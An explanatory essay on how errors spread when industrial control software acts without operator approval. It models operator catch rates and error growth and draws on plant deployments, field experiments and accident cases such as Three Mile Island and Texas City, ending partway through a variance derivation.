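# How errors spread when automated industrial systems act without human operators

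## How decisions reach the equipment, with and without an operator

Industrial process automation uses instruments, computers and powered valves or motors to run refineries, chemical plants, steelworks, mines and power systems. Simple controllers were already holding temperatures and flows steady before the Second World War. More recently, software models have begun to calculate what those temperatures and flows should be and to recommend new values to the operators in the control room, who accept, amend or refuse them. In some plants the calculated values now go straight to the equipment, including wrong values that an operator would have stopped. Whether such an error persists, grows and spreads, or does no significant harm, depends on the plant, the kind of error and what else could stop it.

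### The layers of a plant

A plant is made up of separately controlled units, such as a reactor, a kiln, a furnace, a haul truck or the inverter that connects a solar farm to the grid. One such unit, a distillation column, separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and the lighter component leaves at the top. More steam separates the mixture more cleanly, up to a point, but also raises the energy bill. The lowest layer of control is the hardware, which consists of sensors that measure flow, temperature, pressure and purity, and valves that change them.

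Regulatory control comes next. It consists of fast, simple feedback loops that hold measured values at their setpoints, a setpoint being the target value for a controller. A steam controller with a setpoint of 10 tonnes an hour compares the flowmeter's reading with 10 and moves the valve to close the gap. Most controllers in the chemical industry are of the proportional-integral-differential (PID) type, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). If e is the gap and u the signal to the valve, then

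u = K_P e + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D (de/dt)

The three terms respond to the current gap, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change, and the K's are tuning constants. Most chemical processes don't need the third term. Engineers also connect these loops in a cascade, where, for example, a temperature controller supplies the setpoint for a flow controller.

A PID loop controls one variable without accounting for limits elsewhere in the unit. Model predictive control includes those limits in its calculations. At each sampling time, it uses a model to forecast how the unit would respond to different series of moves, selects the lowest-cost series that keeps every variable within its limits, and applies the first move. It then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

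The level above that is economic optimisation, which engineers usually call real-time optimisation. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem, which is to choose the settings u that minimise a cost J(u, d), subject to a model of the plant, y = F(u, d), and its operating limits. Here d stands for disturbances such as a change in the feed. The optimiser sends the answer to the lower controllers as setpoints. In batch production, the answer is a path to follow over time, which *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes as the reference for both predictive and PID controllers. The optimiser typically waits for the plant to settle before calculating. In the traditional scheme, as *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) explains, it also refits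 the model each time to the latest measurements from the settled plant. Refitting keeps the model close to the plant, but it also means that a bad measurement can affect the next decision.

Operators work above all these layers, watching trends and alarms, changing setpoints, and switching controllers to manual when they work poorly. They also talk to people out in the plant, so they learn things that no sensor measures.

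The safety instrumented system is separate from the ordinary controllers. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches a hard limit. This automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, which *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for AI agents that operate chemical processes, lists among its references. Trips can happen while the ordinary controllers are running. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, and in one class of its scenarios a disturbance causes a trip despite the plant's baseline control system.

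None of this machinery reliably catches a wrong setpoint. The flow controller will hold 10.2 tonnes an hour just as steadily if the right number was 9.8. Predictive control enforces only the limits in its model, and the safety system does nothing until the plant is close to danger. A wide range of wrong settings can therefore waste steam, produce off-specification product or slowly foul equipment without triggering the safety system. Operators have traditionally been the ones to question such settings, though engineers can also add automatic checks.

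### One recommendation, two routes

Suppose the feed to the column changes, and the model forecasts that the top product will fall below its purity specification unless steam flow rises by 2 per cent, from 10 to 10.2 tonnes an hour.

In advisory mode the model recommends a setting and a person decides whether to apply it. The recommendation appears on a dashboard, where the operator may see it within a minute or only after the shift handover. The operator then checks it against information that is not among the model's inputs, for example that a technician recalibrated the purity analyser that morning, that the boiler house is short of steam, or that the column behaved badly the last time anyone ran it this hard. The operator may accept the recommendation, try a 1 per cent change first, or refuse. An operator who accepts types 10.2 into the control system, and the flow controller opens the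 valve until the flowmeter reads 10.2. The operator then watches the column for a while, ready to restore the old setting.

An operator correction is any refusal, change or delay that keeps a wrong recommendation from taking full effect. Delay counts because a recommendation caused by a brief sensor fault may disappear from the screen before an operator acts on it.

In closed-loop mode, the model's output reaches the plant without a person's approval. The software writes 10.2 into the flow controller, and the valve moves just as it would if an operator had typed the value. The change no longer waits for an operator, who could have compared it with outside knowledge, halved the step or refused it. Somebody watches the plant afterwards only if that is still their job. Automatic entry prevents typing errors, such as 12.0 for 10.2, and a good recommendation takes effect while the feed that prompted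 it is still in the column.

Refineries have used closed-loop mode for decades, letting predictive controllers write setpoints to the loops below them without operator approval. The newer step is to extend this practice to decisions that operators have mostly kept, which in many plants means the economic targets and, more ambitiously, the response when something goes wrong.

### Errors that stay put and errors that grow

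How much the missing correction matters depends heavily on the error. If the error is bounded, the plant's deviation stays within a fixed limit, however long the error goes uncorrected. For example, if the steam flowmeter reads 1 per cent low, the controller holds the reading at 10.2 while the true flow is about 10.3. The cost of the wasted steam accumulates, but after six months the column is no further from its proper state than it was on the first day.

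With a compounding error, each decision starts from the deviation that the last one left and makes it larger. In a distillation column, for example, above a certain vapour rate the rising vapour carries liquid up with it, and more steam makes separation worse. If a model omits this turning point and the column crosses it, the model responds to the drop in purity by recommending 2 per cent more steam. Purity drops again, and the model recommends another 2 per cent. After ten rounds, the steam flow is 22 per cent above where it began and the product is worse than if the flow had not been changed. An operator who saw purity fall after two increases in a row would probably have stopped. In closed-loop mode, the increases may continue until the valve is fully open, an automatic limit blocks the next step or the safety system trips the column.

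### Approval, supervision and neither

People use "human in the loop" for different arrangements. If a person has to approve each action, nothing happens while that person is unavailable. If a person supervises and can intervene, the action goes ahead unless they object, so stopping a bad action depends on their noticing it in time. Without supervision, nobody can stop the action, although somebody may read the log later. Advisory mode always involves approval. Closed-loop mode may or may not have a supervisor, and companies do not always make clear which in their announcements about autonomy.

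*A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, describes the human as "a gate on the loop" and chooses the type of gate by the pace of the work. For day-ahead plans and outage schedules, a person reviews every cycle, which takes hours to days. When a grid reschedules its generation within the day, the person checks at intervals of minutes to hours. When agents make market commitments for a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and batteries that trades as one, the only check is an audit afterwards, because nobody can withdraw a signed commitment.

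### Three deployments in late 2026

Evonik Oxeno, a subsidiary of the German chemical company Evonik, uses models to advise operators at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models come from a project called COMPAS, and their tasks include helping to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules. According to *When the Plant Thinks Ahead*, a November 2026 article on Evonik's website, the team simulated more than a million operating scenarios and then trained fast models to reproduce the results. A recommendation now takes seconds, and the operator makes the final decision. The company reports that the first applications cut steam use per unit of product by about 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by over 8.8 per cent.

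The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that Evonik's researchers published the method in a journal in October 2026. They found that daily steam use fell by an average of 6 per cent after the dashboard arrived in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the fall. Automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system is in development. Evonik and Imubit (2026) also announced a pilot in Singapore in which Imubit's software gives staff insights in "open-loop" (advisory) mode before the companies consider going further.

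At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several software agents directly control the acid gas removal unit, which washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution and uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that score well. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied them, states that it trained them on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability there and then introduced them in three phases. It initially reported 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, around 5 per cent less power use and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". It announced these results before the detailed evaluation was finished and gave no baseline for them. The decrease in manual intervention suggests that operators could still step in and sometimes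 did, which would make this supervised closed-loop operation. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the plant's own safety and interlock functions remained intact.

The announcements in the third case use the boldest language and give the least detail. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-room platform that makes both "recommendations and automated decisions", and announced it as autonomous control-room operations for the petrochemical producer Borouge International. The companies had demonstrated a proof of concept on a live plant at the Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. In its own release, Borouge said the technology had the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, cut downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent. It did not claim to have achieved these gains, and its next step was to assess whether to extend the technology.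 Neither release specifies which actions the software took without approval. Borouge (2025) had already announced a similar trial with another supplier, Yokogawa, at the same site.

Honeywell's release also mentions predictions that came 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) attributes that result to pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies of an assistant that warns operators and leaves the response to them. The result is therefore evidence about the software's forecasts, but little evidence about how well it acts on them. Honeywell has been more reserved about a different product, which runs buildings. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the company's technology chief had not switched on the autonomous mode and expected people to stay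 in the loop for perhaps two to three years.

Fadhili is ahead of most industrial sites. According to the technology publication TechTarget, AI agents in industry mostly coordinate work around the machines, such as routing a repair job or checking for a spare part, and few organisations use them in production.

### Why firms take operators out of routine decisions

One attraction of automation is consistency. Different shifts run the same unit differently, and Honeywell promises that its agents will let operators get better results "day after day". The software itself must also be consistent. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that an algorithm whose answer varies slightly each time may be suitable for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. But a perfectly consistent system will also repeat a mistake every time the same conditions return.

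When disturbances arrive faster than a plant can settle, an optimiser that waits for it to settle loses money, and waiting for approval adds to the loss.

Saving energy is the best-quantified reason for removing the operator, though the figures are stronger evidence for using the models than for removing the operator. Evonik explains that plants like its own often run with a safety margin to keep the product within specification, and that this uses extra energy. Its models find settings closer to the limit. But operators still made every decision when the models achieved the 6 per cent steam saving, so that figure doesn't show how much more closed-loop operation would save.

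Honeywell presents its platform as an answer to the retirement of long-serving operators. It says the platform would let less experienced staff run a plant with a veteran's knowledge and give each operator broader responsibilities. Koch also observes that experienced people are leaving faster than they can pass on what they know.

The last reason is danger. Aker BP is building three oil and gas platforms for its Yggdrasil project, more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, and plans to start production in 2027. Two of them will normally have nobody on board, which reduces workers' exposure to offshore hazards. People will still be involved in decisions, since Aker BP will run the platforms from a control room in Stavanger. Koch, whose company supplies the control systems, holds that human operators should keep final authority. The longer-term aim is a high degree of autonomous operation,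 including a one-button start-up sequence.

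## What operators correct and how reliably they do it

In the distillation-column example, an operator who doubts the advice to raise steam flow from 10 to 10.2 tonnes an hour can respond in at least four ways. Many of the reasons for doubt come from outside the model's data.

### Ways to correct a recommendation

The simplest correction is to reject the new value and leave the steam at 10. Operators sometimes reject a whole method rather than a single value, as some in car-parts plants did with control policies that software had learned.

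Another option is to apply half the change by typing 10.1. If 10.2 was right, the plant gets part of the benefit now and the operator can add the rest in an hour. If 10 was right, the deviation is half as large, and the column's response may show that something is wrong with the advice.

Waiting lets the errors from brief sensor faults disappear, sometimes before the operator has seen them, but it delays good recommendations just as long.

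Operators can also narrow a controller's permitted range. Predictive controllers usually let them set high and low limits for each variable, so an operator who distrusts the controller may confine the steam to between 9.9 and 10.1. Unlike a refusal, this correction stays in force after the shift ends. That is useful if the model is wrong every night, but a limit that made sense during a boiler repair can keep costing money for months because nobody remembers why it is there. If the two limits are equal, the controller can't move the steam at all, although the display may still show the controller as on.

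Operators may override a model for reasons that are missing from the data it receives. A pump that sounds as if it is full of gravel probably has vapour bubbles collapsing inside it, a smell of solvent may mean a leaking seal, and maintenance on the unit next door may be about to take away some of the cooling water. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a similar case from the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software recommended a box size for each order. Workers changed the box size in two ways, both of which look like an override in a log. They managed to pack some orders into smaller boxes, because the software ignored the fact that some goods fold or squash. They also switched to larger boxes, and the researchers who studied the warehouses suspected that they did this to save themselves effort.

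### A buffer outside the design documents

Operators' corrections act as a safety buffer that nobody designed. Engineers size a relief valve for a particular flow and pressure, document the calculation and test the valve, but they don't normally document that operators will stop most of the optimiser's mistakes. Any performance figure from advisory mode includes the effect of these corrections. Evonik's 6 per cent steam saving, for instance, came from settings that operators had let through. A company could run a badly flawed model in advisory mode for two years, get good results and find the flaw in the first week of closed-loop operation.

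Incident records are unlikely to reveal the buffer, because a refused recommendation leads to no incident. Even much more serious events go unreported. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, estimate that companies should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but that the actual ratio is about 2. They define a near miss as an event that reached the last one or two safeguards, or the discovery of a failed safeguard. An operator's refusal to type 10.2 falls far short of that definition.

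### When removing the operator adds errors

Operators also make mistakes, including refusing good advice, so the buffer they provide has a downside. A short calculation shows when it is worth having.

Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that operators stop or put right before they do harm. Let w be the share of right recommendations that operators spoil, by refusing them or changing them for the worse. Errors then reach the plant by two routes. The operators miss a share 1 − c of the wrong recommendations, which contributes e(1 − c). They also spoil a share w of the right ones, which make up 1 − e of the total, and this contributes (1 − e)w. The joint error rate is

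e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without the operators, the error rate is simply e. Removing them therefore raises the number of errors only if e is larger than the joint rate, which simplifies to

ec > (1 − e)w

The left side is what the operators catch and the right side is what they spoil.

Suppose first that e = 0.01, c = 0.95 and w = 0.001. Out of 100,000 recommendations, 1,000 are wrong. The operators catch 950 of them and miss 50. They also introduce errors into 99 of the 99,000 correct ones, so 149 errors reach the plant. Without the operators, 1,000 errors would reach it, nearly seven times as many.

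With a better model and operators who change slightly more correct recommendations to wrong ones (e = 0.001, c = 0.95, w = 0.002), only 100 recommendations in 100,000 are wrong, and the operators catch 95 of them. But they also spoil about 200 of the 99,900 correct ones, which leaves about 205 errors in all. Without the operators there would be 100. These operators are as good at spotting mistakes as the first group, but the model makes too few mistakes for their corrections to outnumber the errors they add. At these values of c and w, operators add more errors than they remove once the model's error rate falls below about 0.21 per cent. A plant can cross this threshold by improving its model, even if its operators perform exactly as before.

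An error count gives a little wasted steam the same weight as a flooded column. If the errors that operators catch would cost L on average, and the ones they introduce cost M, removing the operators raises the expected cost when ecL > (1 − e)wM. In the second case, this happens when L is more than about 2.1 times M. Operators who refuse too many small savings but reliably stop the rare recommendation that would flood the column may be well worth keeping, even though they double the number of errors.

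The formula also treats each recommendation as separate, while a model may plan several moves together. It might raise the feed now because it intends to raise the steam ten minutes later. An operator who accepts the first move and refuses the second can leave the column worse off than if the model or the operator had made both decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse this mathematically. They represent a person's actual behaviour as a mixture,

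π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

where π_alg is the algorithm's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation), π_base is the person's usual practice and θ is the degree to which the person follows the algorithm. They construct examples in which the mixture does better than either policy alone and others in which it does worse than both. Even rare departures from the algorithm's advice can, in the worst case, lead to arbitrarily poor results. It follows that a model's record in advisory mode can understate its closed-loop performance as well as flatter it.

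### A natural test at a child-welfare hotline

Measuring c requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and working organisations rarely know this. One of the best tests comes from outside industry, at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate allegations of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. The highest-scoring cases also carried a flag that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise.

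The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had scored some families on incorrect histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen, in a dataset of 11,802 hotline referrals.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of those flagged wrongly. This gap of nine percentage points is real but modest evidence that they detected wrong flags. They rejected 43 per cent of the wrong flags, but not all of those rejections show detection, because workers rejected about a third of all flags and would have rejected some wrong ones by chance.

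Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated cases that deserved a flag at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Home visits supported the workers' judgement. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

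De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that workers could still hear the call and look up the correct history in the original records. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. Plant operators often have the same two advantages, since they can see the raw trends and many of them ran the unit before it had an optimiser. Newer staff lack the second advantage, and skills may fade once software takes over the decisions. The comparison is also limited because the faulty scores were not randomly assigned, most of them were only slightly wrong, and considering one family's case is a different task from watching a whole unit.

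### Merchants who overrode the computer

Retail offers better experiments on the cost of overrides because a shop can measure the profit on each product. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode the tool 71.24 per cent of the time. Unless the tool was wrong most of the time, w must have been very large.

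Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones, a difference the average does not show. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant who knows the market can add more. The nearest equivalent in a plant is probably an unfamiliar feedstock or the first weeks after a rebuild.

The two researchers then ran another large experiment with a colleague, at a spare-parts chain, and got the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants adjust the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with unadjusted automation. A plant could do the same by letting operators correct the purity reading that goes into the model instead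 of the steam setpoint that comes out. The results don't prove that this would work better, since the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to its appendix, the tenth of products that had earned the highest gross margin the year before accounted for about 66 per cent of the net benefit from merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97 per cent. Changes to some groups of low-margin products reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants adjusted about 79 per cent of those in the low-margin half, compared with about 82 per cent in the high-margin half. Letting them adjust only the top fifth would have kept almost all the benefit and saved most of the work.

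Kesavan and colleagues also separate the good that an adjustment does from the noise it adds. If ε is the algorithm's forecast error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Any change adds its own variance, var(η). It improves the forecast only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's error to outweigh this added variance, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½ var(η). In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. This is the same comparison as ec against (1 − e)w, applied to decisions that are a matter of degree. A merchant, or an operator, can therefore have useful private knowledge and still make the result worse.

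### Operators in a simulated control room

Control rooms are the most relevant setting, but the evidence from them is more about handling faults than catching bad advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. A second had prioritised alarms, a third had these plus on-screen procedures, and a fourth also had an AI system that detected faults and recommended recovery steps.

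Everyone faced three faults. In the easiest, an automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a temperature control failed, alarms flooded the screen and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers fitted a statistical model, a Bayesian network, to the results from 87 participants and estimated these chances of success:

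| Fault | Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | The same, plus AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nitrogen supply | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Temperature control, with alarm flood | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The biggest differences are between the rows. People with the same training went from almost always succeeding to failing more than half the time as the fault became harder and the number of alarms grew. A single catch rate for "the operator" is therefore likely to mislead, because the rate may be lowest when an error matters most.

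The effect of the AI advice is harder to judge. It helped people react and recover faster in the two easier scenarios. In the hardest one, the Bayesian network puts the AI group below both groups that had prioritised alarms without it, but a logistic regression puts the AI group highest, at 0.45. The raw error rates of the third and fourth groups did not differ significantly in any scenario. The evidence for prioritising alarms is stronger, because doing so significantly reduced errors in the hardest scenario.

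In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some who tried to follow both thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI. Others skipped crucial steps. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

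In a related experiment with 47 participants, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI support improved performance and reduced workload. The paper also warns that people could rely on the support too much and pay less attention to the plant. Neither experiment was designed to measure how often experienced operators catch a deliberately wrong setpoint, which is the number required for the formula.

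### The tenfold credit for answering an alarm

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), safety engineers estimate risk by multiplying how often a fault occurs by the probability that each independent safeguard fails to stop it. They can count an operator's response to an alarm as one of these safeguards. By convention, they assume that an operator who has a clear alarm and a known response fails about one time in ten, which reduces the estimated risk tenfold.

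Official guidance supports the convention. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one failure in ten as typical for a well-designed system. It allows one in a hundred at best, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that a company claiming more than a tenfold reduction must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which brings stricter requirements. In practice, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some engineers give the operator no credit at all, while others claim more than a tenfold reduction.

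*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of the international standard IEC 61511. A reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. Precautions against ignition, the temperature controller, the operator's response to a low-flow alarm and restricted access to the area each reduce the risk by a factor of ten, and a relief valve reduces it by a factor of a hundred. Multiplying these together gives a serious fire once in ten million years, or once in a million years without the operator's response.

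The same draft gives a trained person's failure rate as 1 per cent without stress and between 50 and 100 per cent under stress. Those figures are close to the results from the simulated control room, where the estimated failure rate was 1 or 2 per cent for the easy fault and between 48 and 78 per cent for the hard one. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, because most of the participants were students with an hour's training. It is still a reason to doubt the one-in-ten figure for any alarm that is likely to arrive with fifty others.

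Few companies know their own figure. Bridges and colleagues, two of whom helped originate LOPA, complain that its users pick values from lists without checking that they hold at the plant. Most of the companies they deal with have a programme for testing equipment but none for testing how people respond to critical alarms. People can also disable a working safeguard. In several company studies, a relief valve itself failed 0.1 to 2 per cent of the time, while the chance that someone had left a shut-off valve beside it closed was about 1 to 4 per cent, even with a tag saying it must stay open.

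The convention doesn't supply a value for c. An alarm signals that something is wrong and, if the plant follows good practice, comes with written instructions for responding, whereas a wrong recommendation looks like a right one. The catch rate of 0.95 in the worked cases is therefore generous, since it is higher than the credit safety engineers usually give an operator who has an alarm. Plant logs might give a better estimate.

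Under LOPA, an analyst may also count any one work group only once in a scenario, because people who have made one mistake are likely to make a related one. In advisory mode, the shift that approved a bad setpoint must also answer the alarm it causes, so the two checks are not independent. Closed-loop mode removes the approval but keeps the alarm response, so the loss of protection may be smaller than it would be if the checks were independent.

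### Automation bias

The main reason to doubt that operators catch most errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when an operator types in the recommended 10.2 despite a note on the desk about a faulty analyser. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no warning. The catch rate covers only errors of commission, because an error of omission involves no recommendation to refuse.

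Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong advice from clinical software made clinicians 26 per cent more likely to judge incorrectly than if they had received no advice. This shows that people check less reliably when they see the machine's answer first, though it falls far short of showing that they stop catching errors.

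How much automation bias a study finds seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the studies found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Operators are experts with a strong interest in not damaging the column, so results from online workers probably overstate how prone operators are to automation bias.

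People also tend to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, raises w. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, but their training did not seem to make them correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. If the same is true of operators, training them to be suspicious will raise the catch rate but will not reduce how often they reject correct recommendations.

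### Three Mile Island and Texas City

The human check can fail badly. In two well-documented accidents, trained people were present for hours while the plant became more dangerous. Neither accident involved an optimiser or a learned model.

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed to release pressure, but it then stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water and cut the flow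 back. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and by then the core had suffered severe damage.

In the formula's terms, the operators spoiled a right decision. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission put only part of the blame on them. Their training had taught them to fear overfilling the system, more than a hundred alarms had gone off in the first minutes, and operators at another plant of similar design had made much the same mistake 18 months earlier without the lesson reaching Three Mile Island.

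At BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, the operators' failure was mainly that they did not notice a distillation tower was overfilling. They were restarting the tower and pumped liquid into it for more than three hours while letting almost none out. The written procedure required the outlet valve to be under automatic level control, but they kept it in manual because a low level could interrupt the flow to a furnace and damage it. In most earlier start-ups, operators had also run the level higher than the procedure allowed. The level sensor covered only the bottom few metres of the tower and was badly calibrated. Shortly before the explosion, it showed about 2.4 metres and falling, when the liquid stood at about 48 metres. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound.

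When the pressure rose, the operators opened the outlet. The hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, which made the tower's contents boil and spill over the top. The overflow reached an open vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 report that the control-room display showed the flows into and out of the tower on different screens, and that operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

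## How an uncorrected error grows from one decision to the next

Once an error has reached the plant, it may fade, persist or grow if nobody corrects it, and an operator's correction matters far more in some of these cases than in others. Comparing the errors that operators catch with the ones they introduce doesn't account for this difference.

### A model of the deviation

Let x be the distance between the plant's actual state and the right one, in degrees, tonnes or any other suitable unit. Each decision adds a fresh error d, which for now has the same size and direction every time. The growth factor, a, multiplies the existing deviation from one decision to the next if nobody corrects it. The correction probability, p, is the chance at each decision that somebody notices the accumulated deviation and removes it. After the next decision, the deviation is

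a·x + d, with probability 1 − p
0, with probability p

The correction probability p is different from the catch rate c. An operator who approves everything, but checks the plant's trends every hour and corrects any problems, has a catch rate near zero and a useful p. Closed-loop mode reduces p to zero only if people stop checking the trends and no automatic check replaces that review.

If p is zero, the deviation after n decisions is d(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). With corrections it rises and falls, so the useful figure is its long-run average, m. The average deviation after the next decision is (1 − p)(a·m + d), and in the long run this must equal m again. Solving for m gives

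m = (1 − p)d / (1 − a(1 − p))

The formula holds only if a(1 − p) is below 1. Otherwise corrections come too rarely to offset the growth, and the average rises without limit.

### A mixing tank, a stockpile and a reactor

Suppose that between decisions a fifth of a mixing tank's contents flows out and clean feed replaces it. The tank keeps 80 per cent of any excess additive, so a = 0.8. If the dosing model adds 1 kilogram too much each time, the excess climbs towards 5 kilograms and levels off, because the outflow then removes 1 kilogram between doses. The excess levels off even without an operator, but an operator who corrects the tank at one decision in five (p = 0.2) lowers the average to about 2.2 kilograms.

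A stockpile of ore in front of a mill has a = 1, because ore left over from one hour is still there the next. If the dispatch model sends one truckload too many every hour, the pile is 100 loads too big after 100 uncorrected decisions, and it keeps growing. With p = 0.2, the average excess is only 4 loads.

Some reactors have a growth factor above 1. When a reaction gives off heat, a higher temperature makes it run faster and give off more heat. If the cooling doesn't keep up, an excess of 1 degree may become 1.1 degrees by the next decision. If the model also adds an error of 0.1 degree each time, the formula gives an excess of 116 degrees after 50 uncorrected decisions, more than 1,100 times the original error. A real reactor would have shut down automatically long before then. With p = 0.2, the average excess is about 0.67 degrees.

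The table expresses these results as multiples of d and adds a case with faster growth.

| Growth factor a | After 50 decisions with no correction | Average if p = 0.2 | Standard deviation if p = 0.2 | Share of decisions that leave more than 100d if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5d | 2.2d | 1.6d | none |
| 1 | 50d | 4d | 4.5d | about 1 in 6 billion |
| 1.1 | 1,164d | 6.7d | 18.6d | 0.3% |
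| 1.2 | about 45,500d | 20d | infinite | 2.3% |

The averages for the tank, the stockpile and the reactor look fairly similar when corrections are regular, but they diverge as corrections become rarer. Suppose a company moves to closed-loop mode and keeps a supervisor who corrects the plant a quarter as often, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The tank's average excess rises from 2.2 to 4 kilograms, and the stockpile's rises from 4 loads to 19. For the reactor, a(1 − p) becomes 1.045, so the average grows without limit. This would be hard to predict from the record in advisory mode.

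A constant d represents a systematic error, such as a wrong coefficient in the model. Random errors partly cancel. If d is the typical size of a random error, the stockpile would typically be off by about 10d after 100 decisions instead of 100d. Cancellation helps less in the reactor, where the typical deviation would still be about 256d after 50 decisions.

### When the average hides the swings

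In the last row of the table, the average is a modest 20d and the standard deviation is infinite. The reason is that variance depends on the square of the deviation, which grows by a² at each uncorrected decision. It therefore stays finite only if

a²(1 − p) < 1

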